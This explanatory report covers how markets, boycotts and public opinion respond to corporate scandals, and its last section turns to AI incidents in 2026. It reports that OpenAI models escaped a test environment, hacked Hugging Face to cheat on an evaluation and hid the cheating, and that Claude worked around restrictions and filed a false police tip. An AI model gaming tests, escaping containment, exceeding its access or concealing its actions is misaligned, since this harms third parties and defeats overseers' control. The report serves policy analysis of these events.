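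A single result like this could be chance, since many stocks move by 2 percent on an ordinary day for reasons unrelated to the market. Averaging 100 unrelated cases reduces that noise to about 0.2 percent. The reputational penalty is harder to measure, because researchers usually know only what a company eventually paid, while investors had to guess that amount on the first day. Event studies also cover only harm that became public, and DuPont's shareholders could not react in 1984 to a decision they did not know about.

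### Pollution, fraud and recalls

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, used this method on companies that broke environmental law. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, they collected 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and knew the fine in 148 of them. Share prices fell significantly, and companies with larger penalties lost more. But the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so little or none of the drop could be a loss of reputation.

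Estimates for any one company are rough, but the average result has held up better. An earlier version of the study, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), reported that penalties varied widely and were very hard to predict, so investors' first guesses were probably often wrong. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the average result with the original data and again found no significant reputational penalty in more recent cases. It also found that average legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' market value, so if legal penalties are the main deterrent to pollution, that deterrent has weakened.

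Fraud against investors costs companies much more. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 American companies that the government had pursued for misstating their accounts. The legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. They estimated that the market value lost through damaged reputations was more than 7.5 times all the penalties combined, excluding the part of the fall in share prices that only corrected their earlier inflation.

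These studies cover different offenses, so something other than the victim's identity could explain the gap. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo avoided much of this problem by studying one industry in Britain, using penalties that financial regulators announced between 2001 and 2011. They found that reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, but found no such loss when it had hurt third parties. Their sample was only about 40 announcements, but the contrast is consistent with the American studies.

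The likely reason is that customers and investors can take their money elsewhere. A cheated investor can demand a higher return before lending again, and a cheated customer can choose another supplier, but people who live near a polluting factory may buy nothing from its owner. Even customers have little power if they cannot switch suppliers. *Environmental Violations in the Power Sector* (2024) found that violations did not affect power companies' operating income but placed a financial burden on their customers, and that competition between suppliers eased this burden.

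The evidence on dangerous products is less consistent. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found in 1985 that drug and car recalls cost shareholders much more than the direct expense of the recall. In 1988, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly rechecked the car data and found little evidence of significant shareholder losses. Car recalls are common and the repairs are free, so buyers may not think worse of the brand.

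### BP after the 2010 oil spill

In April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP was leasing to drill in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and about 206 million gallons of oil escaped before engineers sealed the well. The victims were mostly bystanders, but drivers knew which company was responsible and could usually find another gas station nearby.

Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2014), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, compared BP stations with stations in areas that had no BP outlet after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In May 2010, BP's price fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the others, or about 18 percent of a typical station's markup. The average fall over the five months before officials declared the well permanently sealed was only 1.1 cents. Sales to drivers using fleet cards, which businesses and local governments give their staff, were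 4.2 percent lower over those months and 7.5 percent lower in June, the worst month. Prices then recovered, but fleet sales were still down at the end of the year. Other customers may have reacted differently, but no data on their purchases were available.

By a rough calculation, this was a small loss for BP. If 11,000 stations each sold 4,000 gallons a day for 150 days, and all customers reacted as the fleet drivers did, lower prices and lost sales would have cost the stations about $120 million. BP has paid more than $60 billion in fines, settlements and claims, about 500 times as much. Independent dealers own or lease most gas stations, so part of the loss fell on people who had nothing to do with the rig.

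BP had advertised itself as "Beyond Petroleum" from 2000 to 2008, and respondents to a 2008 survey ranked it the greenest of the major oil companies. Barrage and colleagues found that prices fell less where BP had advertised more, although the campaign could have made the backlash worse if customers had felt deceived.

Because BP might have advertised most in places where people already liked it, the researchers used the number of elections for mayor, governor and senator that each area held during the campaign to estimate the effect of advertising. Political advertising crowds out other advertising, and the election calendar has nothing to do with local opinions of BP. An extra $3.6 million of earlier advertising in an area raised BP's price during the spill by an estimated 1.4 cents, enough to offset the average fall. The effect seemed strongest in places with more hybrid cars and more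 supporters of environmental groups. BP's share of gas stations later fell by about 6 percent in areas with little advertising, but showed no clear fall in areas with more.

The advertising may have persuaded drivers that the spill was bad luck, though a national commission blamed it on a series of identifiable mistakes by BP and its contractors. If green advertising protects a company as well as safer drilling does, and costs less, then customers' concern for the environment gives the company a reason to buy advertising.

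McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash (2022), in *Penalties for industrial accidents*, compared BP with a weighted mix of 15 other brands, mainly Shell, whose survey ratings had closely matched BP's before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. On a scale from −100 to +100, BP's rating fell by more than 50 points relative to the mix, and it was still about 15 points behind in 2017. BP's share price fell sharply in the first two months after the spill, but its stock market returns over the next seven years were not significantly lower than expected. Shareholders did not necessarily recover their losses, because a share that loses half its value and then earns ordinary returns is still worth much less than if it had never fallen.

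McGuire and colleagues found no lasting damage to other oil companies. However, Heflin and Wallace (2017) found in *The BP Oil Spill* that others drilling in American waters also lost value in the short run, and that those that had disclosed more about their environmental practices lost less. Investors probably expected stricter rules for all offshore drilling and thought the companies that had disclosed more would cope better.

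### Volkswagen and diesel

In September 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The fraud hurt both the people who breathed the exhaust and the buyers who had paid extra for a "clean" car.

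Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value, or roughly €25 billion, in the two trading days after its diesel emissions cheating became public in 2015. Fines, buybacks and settlements later cost the company more than €30 billion, so the initial fall is not clear evidence of a separate reputational penalty, even though customers were among the victims. These costs were unusually large partly because American authorities made the company compensate those customers.

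*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the scandal also lowered the value American buyers placed on other German carmakers' cars by an average of $2,057 and cut those carmakers' annual sales by 34.6 percent. The sales figure compares actual sales with a model's prediction of sales without the scandal. It relies heavily on that prediction, because BMW's American sales fell by less than 10 percent in 2016 and those of Mercedes-Benz hardly changed. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size. The finding suggests that innocent companies can have a reason to want stricter policing of their competitors.

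In Europe, buyers turned away from diesel more than from Volkswagen. Henry's *Is diesel making a comeback in Europe?* reports that diesel's share of new cars fell from about 50 percent in 2015 to under 10 percent in 2025. Volkswagen was still the best-selling brand in the European Union in 2024, with about 11 percent of new cars. *European Vehicle Market Statistics* (2025), from the ICCT, a research group that studies vehicle emissions, shows that 26 percent of those Volkswagens were diesels, compared with about 16 percent of all new cars.

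The scandal was not the only cause of diesel's decline, but electric cars explain little of the early drop. By 2019 diesel's market share had already fallen to about 31 percent, while battery-electric cars had only about 2 percent. Most of the early switching was to gasoline. The Brussels Times' *Diesel car registrations plunge as electric vehicles surge 45-fold across EU* reports that between 2014 and 2024 registrations of new diesel cars fell by 67 percent, while those of gasoline cars, including hybrids, rose by 60 percent. Electric cars are a more plausible cause of recent losses. Eurostat (2026) reports that registrations of new battery-electric cars rose 29.7 percent in 2025, while those of pure diesel cars fell 22 percent.

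City bans better match the timing of the early decline. In February 2018 a German federal court ruled that cities could ban older diesels to meet air-quality limits, and Hamburg closed parts of two streets to them that year. Drivers had reason to worry that a new diesel would soon be hard to use or resell. The bans were partly connected to the scandal, which had drawn attention to how much diesels polluted on the road, but an environmental group had begun suing cities over air quality before 2015. Motor1 also cites lower taxes on cleaner cars, more efficient gasoline engines and the EU's plan to end sales of new combustion cars. Nobody has convincingly separated the effects of these causes. The scandal probably sped up a decline that stricter pollution rules and electric cars would have caused later.

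Gasoline engines generally emit less nitrogen oxide than the diesels they replaced but burn more fuel, so the switch replaced some of the harm to city air with harm to the climate.

### When companies give in to boycotts

Boycotts face the collective action problem Mancur Olson described, since one driver who avoids BP has almost no effect on its profits. Barrage and colleagues suggest that people may boycott anyway because of social pressure, or because they value punishing a wrongdoer for its own sake. Other customers find reasons to keep buying. In *Consumer Response to Unethical Corporate Behavior*, Orth, Hoffmann and Brunk (2017) tested and largely confirmed "moral decoupling", in which people judge a company's conduct separately from its product and so can buy the product while disapproving of the conduct.

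The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies that national newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. He estimates that about a quarter of boycotts that reach the national news win some concession. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received heavy coverage, and when their sales or reputation were already declining. King argues that boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's public image, since most have little effect on sales.

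A growing company with a good reputation has the least reason to concede, so boycotts may be less likely to constrain a highly profitable product. King's figures probably overstate how often boycotts succeed, because they cover only boycotts reported in national newspapers, and most never are. A concession may also be only a cosmetic redesign or a promise that nobody checks.

### When buyers can change a product

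Market pressure is most likely to change a product when the harm falls on its buyers, switching is easy, and buyers can see which brands are safer. Few of the products in the case histories met all three conditions. Cigarettes harmed their buyers, but addiction made quitting hard. Facebook's users could leave for free, but they would have left their friends behind, and the number of daily users in the United States and Canada held steady after 2018. Drivers could easily buy gas from a company other than BP, but they could not see which oil company ran the safest rigs.

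An experiment in *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* shows that information about brands can affect buyers' choices even when the buyers are not the ones harmed. Participants chose a gift card, and some then saw a ranking of the companies by how heavily they advertised on misinformation websites. The ranking made people about 8 percentage points more likely to give up their first choice, and those who switched tended to pick a company that advertised less on such sites. The effect on ordinary shopping is probably smaller, because switching gift cards in a survey is easy.

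Buyers rarely get such a ranking unless someone outside the industry makes one, as insurers did with crash-test ratings for cars. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post a letter grade for hygiene in the window. Diners were the people at risk, and they could see the grades and eat elsewhere. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose and that hospital stays for food poisoning fell by 20 percent. But a 2019 reanalysis by Daniel Ho and colleagues found that the result for hospital stays did not hold up, because a large salmonella outbreak had raised the number of illnesses in Southern California before the grades began. The grades appear to have changed what restaurants did on inspection day, but there is no good evidence that fewer people got sick.

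## Survey experiments on scandals and the demand for regulation

Customers and investors mostly punish companies that cheat them, so people harmed in other ways usually need lawmakers to act. Survey experiments provide the best evidence that news of corporate wrongdoing makes voters want stricter rules. The effect was small in the largest study, and researchers know much less about how long it lasts or whether it leads to laws.

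### Bank scandals in six countries

For *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee (2024) surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States in early 2020, and 17,474 of them returned for the first experiment. Each read a short article based on real news coverage, then gave their views on six statements about banks, such as whether executives who take excessive risks should face jail. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most support for regulation.

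The control group read about an ordinary company, such as Office Depot in the United States. Five groups read different versions of a story about a scandal at a large bank in their own country, such as Wells Fargo's treatment of its customers.

| Version of the article | What it contained | Rise in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The details of the scandal | 0.10 |
| Left party | The scandal plus a left-wing party's response | 0.10 |
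| Right party | The scandal plus a right-wing party's response | 0.13 |
| Capture | The scandal plus the close ties between banks and government | 0.12 |
| Victim | The scandal through one victim's experience | 0.11 |

All five versions raised support for regulation, and the differences between them could be due to chance. A rise of 0.1 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving up a full point and nobody else changing. Relative to how much people's scores normally vary, the effect was at most half as large as the team had expected from its earlier, unpublished work. An upbeat article about the bank's chief executive had no significant effect.

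The team ran a second experiment between August and October 2020, using a different bank in each country and only the capture version. The rise was 0.06, half as large as before. Australia and France showed a clear effect in both experiments, while Switzerland showed none in either, perhaps because the Swiss trust their banks more. The effects in Germany and the United States disappeared in the second experiment. Culpepper and colleagues attribute this to the choice of scandal in Germany and the election campaign in the United States. They offered these explanations after seeing the results, but the American one is plausible because other news can draw people's attention away from a bank scandal.

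### Victims, villains and captured regulators

Taeku Lee expected stories about individual victims to be the most persuasive, partly because of his experience as a political organizer. He told Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that these stories worked about as well as a plain account of what the company had done. Victims may still matter in ways the experiment could not detect, such as by filing lawsuits, testifying to lawmakers and persuading reporters to cover a story.

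The team chose the capture version for the second experiment because it produced the most consistent results across countries. It had also done best in an earlier Australian study, Culpepper and Lee's *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal* (2021). In 2018 a public inquiry heard that Commonwealth Bank had charged clients fees after they died, in some cases for more than a decade. That December, 1,200 Australians took part in the study, and some of them read one of three articles about the inquiry. One focused on the victims, another blamed a weak regulator, and a third argued that governments of both parties had let the banks become too powerful.

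All three articles made readers angrier, but none significantly changed the average view on bank regulation. The third article, which blamed both parties, increased support for regulation only among people who did not identify with a party. They made up a quarter of the sample, so the result rests on roughly 60 readers of that article. They may have responded because the article blamed both parties, but 60 readers are too few to show this.

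A clear villain may also increase demand for regulation. In *The Art of the Shitty Deal* (2022), Culpepper and Lee studied the April 2010 Senate hearing on Goldman Sachs. In their 2016 online experiment, people who read articles presenting the bank's chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, as the face of banking felt more negative, blamed banks more for the financial crisis and wanted more regulation than a control group. Because the experiment took place six years after the hearing, it tests the type of story that came out of the hearing, not the hearing's effect at the time.

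### Does anger change people's minds?

CORDIS's *Banks, Popular Backlash, and the Post-Crisis Politics of Financial Regulation*, a summary of the project for its European Union funder, attributes the *Banklash* effect to people's anger about a scandal, which makes them want stricter rules. The main article instead compares two other explanations, that readers learned something new or that they were reminded of what they already thought, and finds more support for learning.

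The best evidence on anger comes from Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*. In 2023 they surveyed 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, some of whom read an article about Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal. Reading it raised support for regulating technology companies in all four countries, by between 0.10 points in Britain and 0.32 points in the United States on a five-point scale. Readers on the left and right reacted about equally. People who had been less angry at technology companies beforehand changed their views more, which suggests that the article did more than stir up existing critics.

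Reading the article raised anger by 1.58 points, and each extra point of anger went with 0.144 points more support for regulation. Multiplying the two gives about 0.23 points, which is nearly the whole effect of the article. But although the researchers randomly chose who read the article, they could not randomly assign anger. Some people may both anger easily and be open to regulation, which would make anger look more important than it is. In the Australian study, all three articles caused anger, but two had no measurable effect on views about regulation. Anger may be necessary for a scandal to change opinion, but it does not seem to be enough.

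The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which may have angered readers independently of the scandal. This makes it hard to tell whether technology scandals move opinion more than bank scandals do.

### How scandals become laws

Culpepper and Lee's *Billionaire Backlash* tries to connect these shifts in opinion to legislation. Lee borrows from the political scientist V. O. Key, who thought politicians worry most about latent opinion because they cannot predict when it will turn into action. A scandal makes action more likely because everyone gets the same information at once, and each angry voter knows that others are angry too.

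The book bases its claim that scandals mainly sway the undecided on a distinction between "hard" and "easy" issues. Most people know they don't understand the hard ones, but on the easy ones they already have a gut reaction, usually the same as their party's. Experiments on the ExxonMobil scandal fit this distinction. Culpepper told Grossmann that reading about the company's early climate research increased support for climate regulation in Britain, France and Germany, and in the United States among Democrats but not Republicans.

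The FTX scandal fits less well, because few people understand cryptocurrency. In the book's survey, as reported in Prospect, 31 percent of Democrats blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 14 percent of Republicans. The share was 42 percent among Democrats who first heard the news from a left-leaning source and 12 percent among Republicans who first heard it from a right-leaning one. An issue can therefore be hard to understand and still divide people by party if they hear different accounts of who was to blame.

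Culpepper thinks the advocates who turn public anger into laws are above all persistent. Before the Goldman Sachs hearing, Senator Carl Levin's staff searched about two million emails from the bank, which had apparently handed them over believing that nobody would read them all. In California, Alastair Mactaggart kept campaigning after the state passed its 2018 privacy law, because technology companies immediately began trying to weaken it. He put a second measure on the 2020 ballot, which legislators could later strengthen but not weaken, and it passed with about 56 percent of the vote. According to Culpepper, Amazon responded by writing a milder privacy law, which Virginia adopted, to keep California's from becoming the national standard.

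Dodd-Frank had no such protection. The hearing had helped Levin get stricter limits on banks' trading for their own profit. But in 2018 Congress freed a group of banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, from the strictest supervision. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and frightened depositors. Tougher supervision might have caught the problem.

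Culpepper expects such erosion and says that scandals get things done "temporarily". More importantly, Lee concedes that the average effect on regulation might be small if researchers pooled every scandal. The book's cases were chosen to show what is possible, so they help explain how a scandal can lead to reform but give little guidance on how likely the next one is to do so.

### Duration, votes and lobbying

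The experiments measured opinions right after people read an article. Congress passed Dodd-Frank almost three months after the Goldman Sachs hearing, and most laws take longer. If the effect of one article fades within weeks, only continued coverage could keep up the pressure. *Banklash* reports only the immediate response, though the team planned to use its repeated surveys to study how long the effects last.

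The researchers also did not observe any votes. The technology study asked people whether they expected to protest, sign a petition, contact a politician or look for more information during the coming year. Those intentions rose significantly in Germany and the United States but not in Britain or France, and people often don't do what they say they will in surveys. In Australia, the banking inquiry was front-page news for much of 2018, yet the opposition Labor Party did not make financial reform central to its unsuccessful 2019 election campaign.

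The experiments also leave out how companies respond. Participants who read about Wells Fargo did not then see an advertisement from the bank or hear a politician warn that regulation would make loans harder to get. In real disputes, companies have months to make such arguments, and they also lobby lawmakers privately.

### What Americans want done about AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. The share saying too fast was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent trusted neither, a larger share than chose either party.

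Other polls also found support for AI regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, who preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative they were offered. Majorities of both parties chose such standards over deregulation, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute favors stronger AI rules, which may have affected its choice of questions. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an academic survey in seven countries, also found broad support for regulation, and political ideology did not predict that support.

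This looks like the latent opinion that Culpepper and Lee describe, and in April 2026 Culpepper predicted that an AI scandal would bring major regulation. The polls only partly support that prediction. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results depend heavily on how researchers word the questions and that people mean different things by "AI". Calling an issue very important also doesn't show that a respondent would change their vote over it.

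Most Americans already favor regulating AI, so a scandal would matter more for making them care about regulation than for changing their views. The Cambridge Analytica experiment suggests that a scandal can make people care more. The article raised the personal importance people gave to technology regulation by 0.44 points, about twice as much as it raised their support for it.

Party politics could still limit how much a scandal raises support for regulation. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that some AI company leaders want a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump opposes one because it might help China. If Republican voters come to see slowing AI as a Democratic cause, AI could become an "easy" issue like climate change, and a scandal would persuade fewer of them.

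Warnings about AI have not had the effect that the experiments found for scandals. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings, including a widely publicized 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, increased public interest in regulating AI. An AI accident might have more effect, because a scandal involves a particular company that has already done something wrong, whereas a warning describes something that might happen.

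The closest experiments on AI tested general messages about the technology instead of news of an accident, so they do not settle this. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of 2,142 Americans a positive account of AI's environmental effects, which reduced their support for regulation. Good news about a bank had no such effect in *Banklash*, perhaps because people have firmer opinions about banks than about AI. AI companies may therefore find it easier than banks did to regain public support after a scandal.

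## What has followed AI incidents so far

Survey experiments show how people react to a scandal they have just read about, but not what companies and lawmakers do next. Recent AI incidents provide some early evidence of that. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and its rivals Anthropic and Meta reported other hacks by their models. By early December OpenAI and Anthropic had changed how they test their models, but Congress had passed no law in response. Lawsuits over harm to chatbot users began earlier, and companies have made larger changes to their products while those suits have been under way.

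Five months is a short period to judge by. Dodd-Frank became law within three months of the Goldman Sachs hearing, but Congress was already considering that bill.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On July 16 it announced an unusually automated attack on its systems, which it had reported to the police. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

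*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment it considered highly isolated. To cheat on the test, the models escaped onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold related material, and broke in. What they found there helped them score higher. No one at OpenAI had directed the attack, and for several days no one there knew about it.

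Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later described the scale of the attack to senators (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, copies of a model that act on their own. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents also spent days trying to hide their cheating.

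The immediate damage was limited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the breach the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models, and attributes it mainly to an unreleased research model. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) notes that none of the other hacks reported around that time involved an escape from a closed test. In those cases the company had given the model internet access, on purpose or by mistake.

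Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Like DuPont with C8, OpenAI knew more about the danger than anyone outside the company. But DuPont's neighbors could not taste C8 in their water, while Hugging Face noticed the attack almost at once.

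OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the breach. California and New York require large AI companies to report a safety incident only if it could kill or badly injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law and has an interest in blaming lobbyists, says that the legislature's version would have covered this incident and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

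### The responses, by date

The table lists the main responses up to early December 2026. "Paperwork" means a company had to write, sign or hand over documents but did not have to change a model or a test.

| Date | Response | Binding or voluntary | What it had changed by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Voluntary | Training and monitoring |
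| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish reports on the breach | Voluntary | Paperwork |
| September 10 | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | A request, so voluntary so far | Paperwork |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Voluntary | Training and testing |
| September 29 | An advocacy group sues OpenAI over the breach | Binding only if the group wins | Nothing yet |
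| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Paperwork |
| September 30 | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue" AI | Neither | Nothing |
| October 9 | Anthropic reports unintended actions by its models and suspends live internet access for internal evaluations | Voluntary | Testing |
| By mid-October | The European Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information | Binding, under an existing law | Paperwork |
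| December 3 | The White House sets accord deadlines of December 31 and January 31 | Voluntary | Not yet due |
| December 4 | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal investigations | Could lead to binding fines | Nothing yet |
| As of December 4 | Three major bills on frontier AI are before Congress | Binding only if one passes | Nothing yet |

Every change to training or testing was voluntary. The only binding response used a law that Europe had passed before the incidents.

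### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused some training in August because of the breach and because tests suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking ability by OpenAI's own standard. The pause lasted two weeks while the company strengthened its test environments, but its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

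*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI set up new monitoring meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and estimated that it uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The article also quotes skeptics who pointed out that outsiders could not check the improvements. Some suspected that a "safety pause" could be a convenient explanation for a training run that was going badly.

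A second incident suggests the first round of fixes was not enough. OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds, and that a model must pass a review before staff can use it and again before release. These measures change how OpenAI develops models, but they are not a constraint in the strict sense, because OpenAI chose them and can reverse them.

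The pauses did not keep products off the market for long. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that a new model was still coming soon and that the slowdown would affect later releases. By November, ARC Prize, which tests AI reasoning, was publishing scores for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Ethyl Corporation's suspension of leaded gasoline in 1925 was also voluntary and lasted about a year.

After reviewing its own models, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, although it described the overall impact of the actions it found as minimal. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies, and usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Claude submitted a false tip about unsolved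 murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

Testing models without internet access is safer for outsiders. But customers use these models online, so a company that tests them offline learns less about how they will behave after release, which may move some of the risk from the laboratory to the public.

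### The White House accord

The federal government's main response so far is a one-page accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that it "formalizes industry self-regulation" as Washington's answer to a run of AI safety failures. The accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

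*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed in December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

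Auditors could still be useful. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face breach comes from METR's outside investigation. But the accord asks for internal standards, so an auditor may only check a company against its own rules. Cigarette companies used voluntary agreements to head off mandatory rules, and the accord could serve the same purpose. It could also be a first step toward mandatory rules, since it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

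### Congress and the courts

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, asked OpenAI for internal communications and technical details about the Hugging Face breach by October 1. He also accused the company of giving the outside investigators too little information (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Altman declined to testify at the September 30 hearing.

Hawley asked why AI companies should not pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that state laws might already allow some claims, but that criminal laws often require human intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that a company would pay even if nobody was careless.

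Most of the disagreement was about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, doubted that China, which restricts the internet so tightly, would allow rogue agents in its own economy. Carmakers and cigarette companies could rarely make such an argument, because a safer American car did not help a rival country.

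*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares the three main proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before sale. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

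It is unclear how much the breach contributed to these bills. Other events also added to the pressure for legislation. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Congress did little with a bipartisan group's 2024 recommendations on AI, and that a bill on children's internet safety has stalled repeatedly.

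Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI, but asked it for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). As of July 27, OpenAI had agreed to neither (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026). The suit came from an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-access law. The group is seeking a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but no money. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

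The breach also started a fight over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that within days, before most of the facts were public, dozens of companies that had nothing to do with the breach urged the government not to ban these models. OpenAI's models were not open-weight, but safety advocates feared that open models would soon match them, and users can sometimes strip out an open model's safeguards.

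### The European investigations

The European Union's AI Act already required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce those rules on August 2, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The requests cover the models' security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot escape.

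*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. The European Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. OpenAI attributes its incident to a model it never put on the market. The Commission may argue that a company that lets a test affect other people's systems has failed to assess its risks, but some lawyers doubt this argument will succeed. If they are right, the strictest AI law in force does not cover the kind of incident that has alarmed people most.

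### Harm to chatbot users

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of them. Other families also sued. The company added safety features at the time of the first suit, and in November 2025 it stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters, citing news reports and questions from regulators. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the company's technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

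Character.AI's ban on chats for teenagers is the largest product change to follow an AI incident so far. It took the company's main product away from a whole group of customers, which goes further than Meta's time limits for teenagers. The company gave up fairly little business, since it said that less than a tenth of its users were under 18. Nobody has measured whether the harm fell, and teenagers can get around the ban by lying about their age or switching to another chatbot.

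OpenAI made a smaller change, introducing parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company. In October 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Garcia had campaigned for the law. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many such chatbots away from children.

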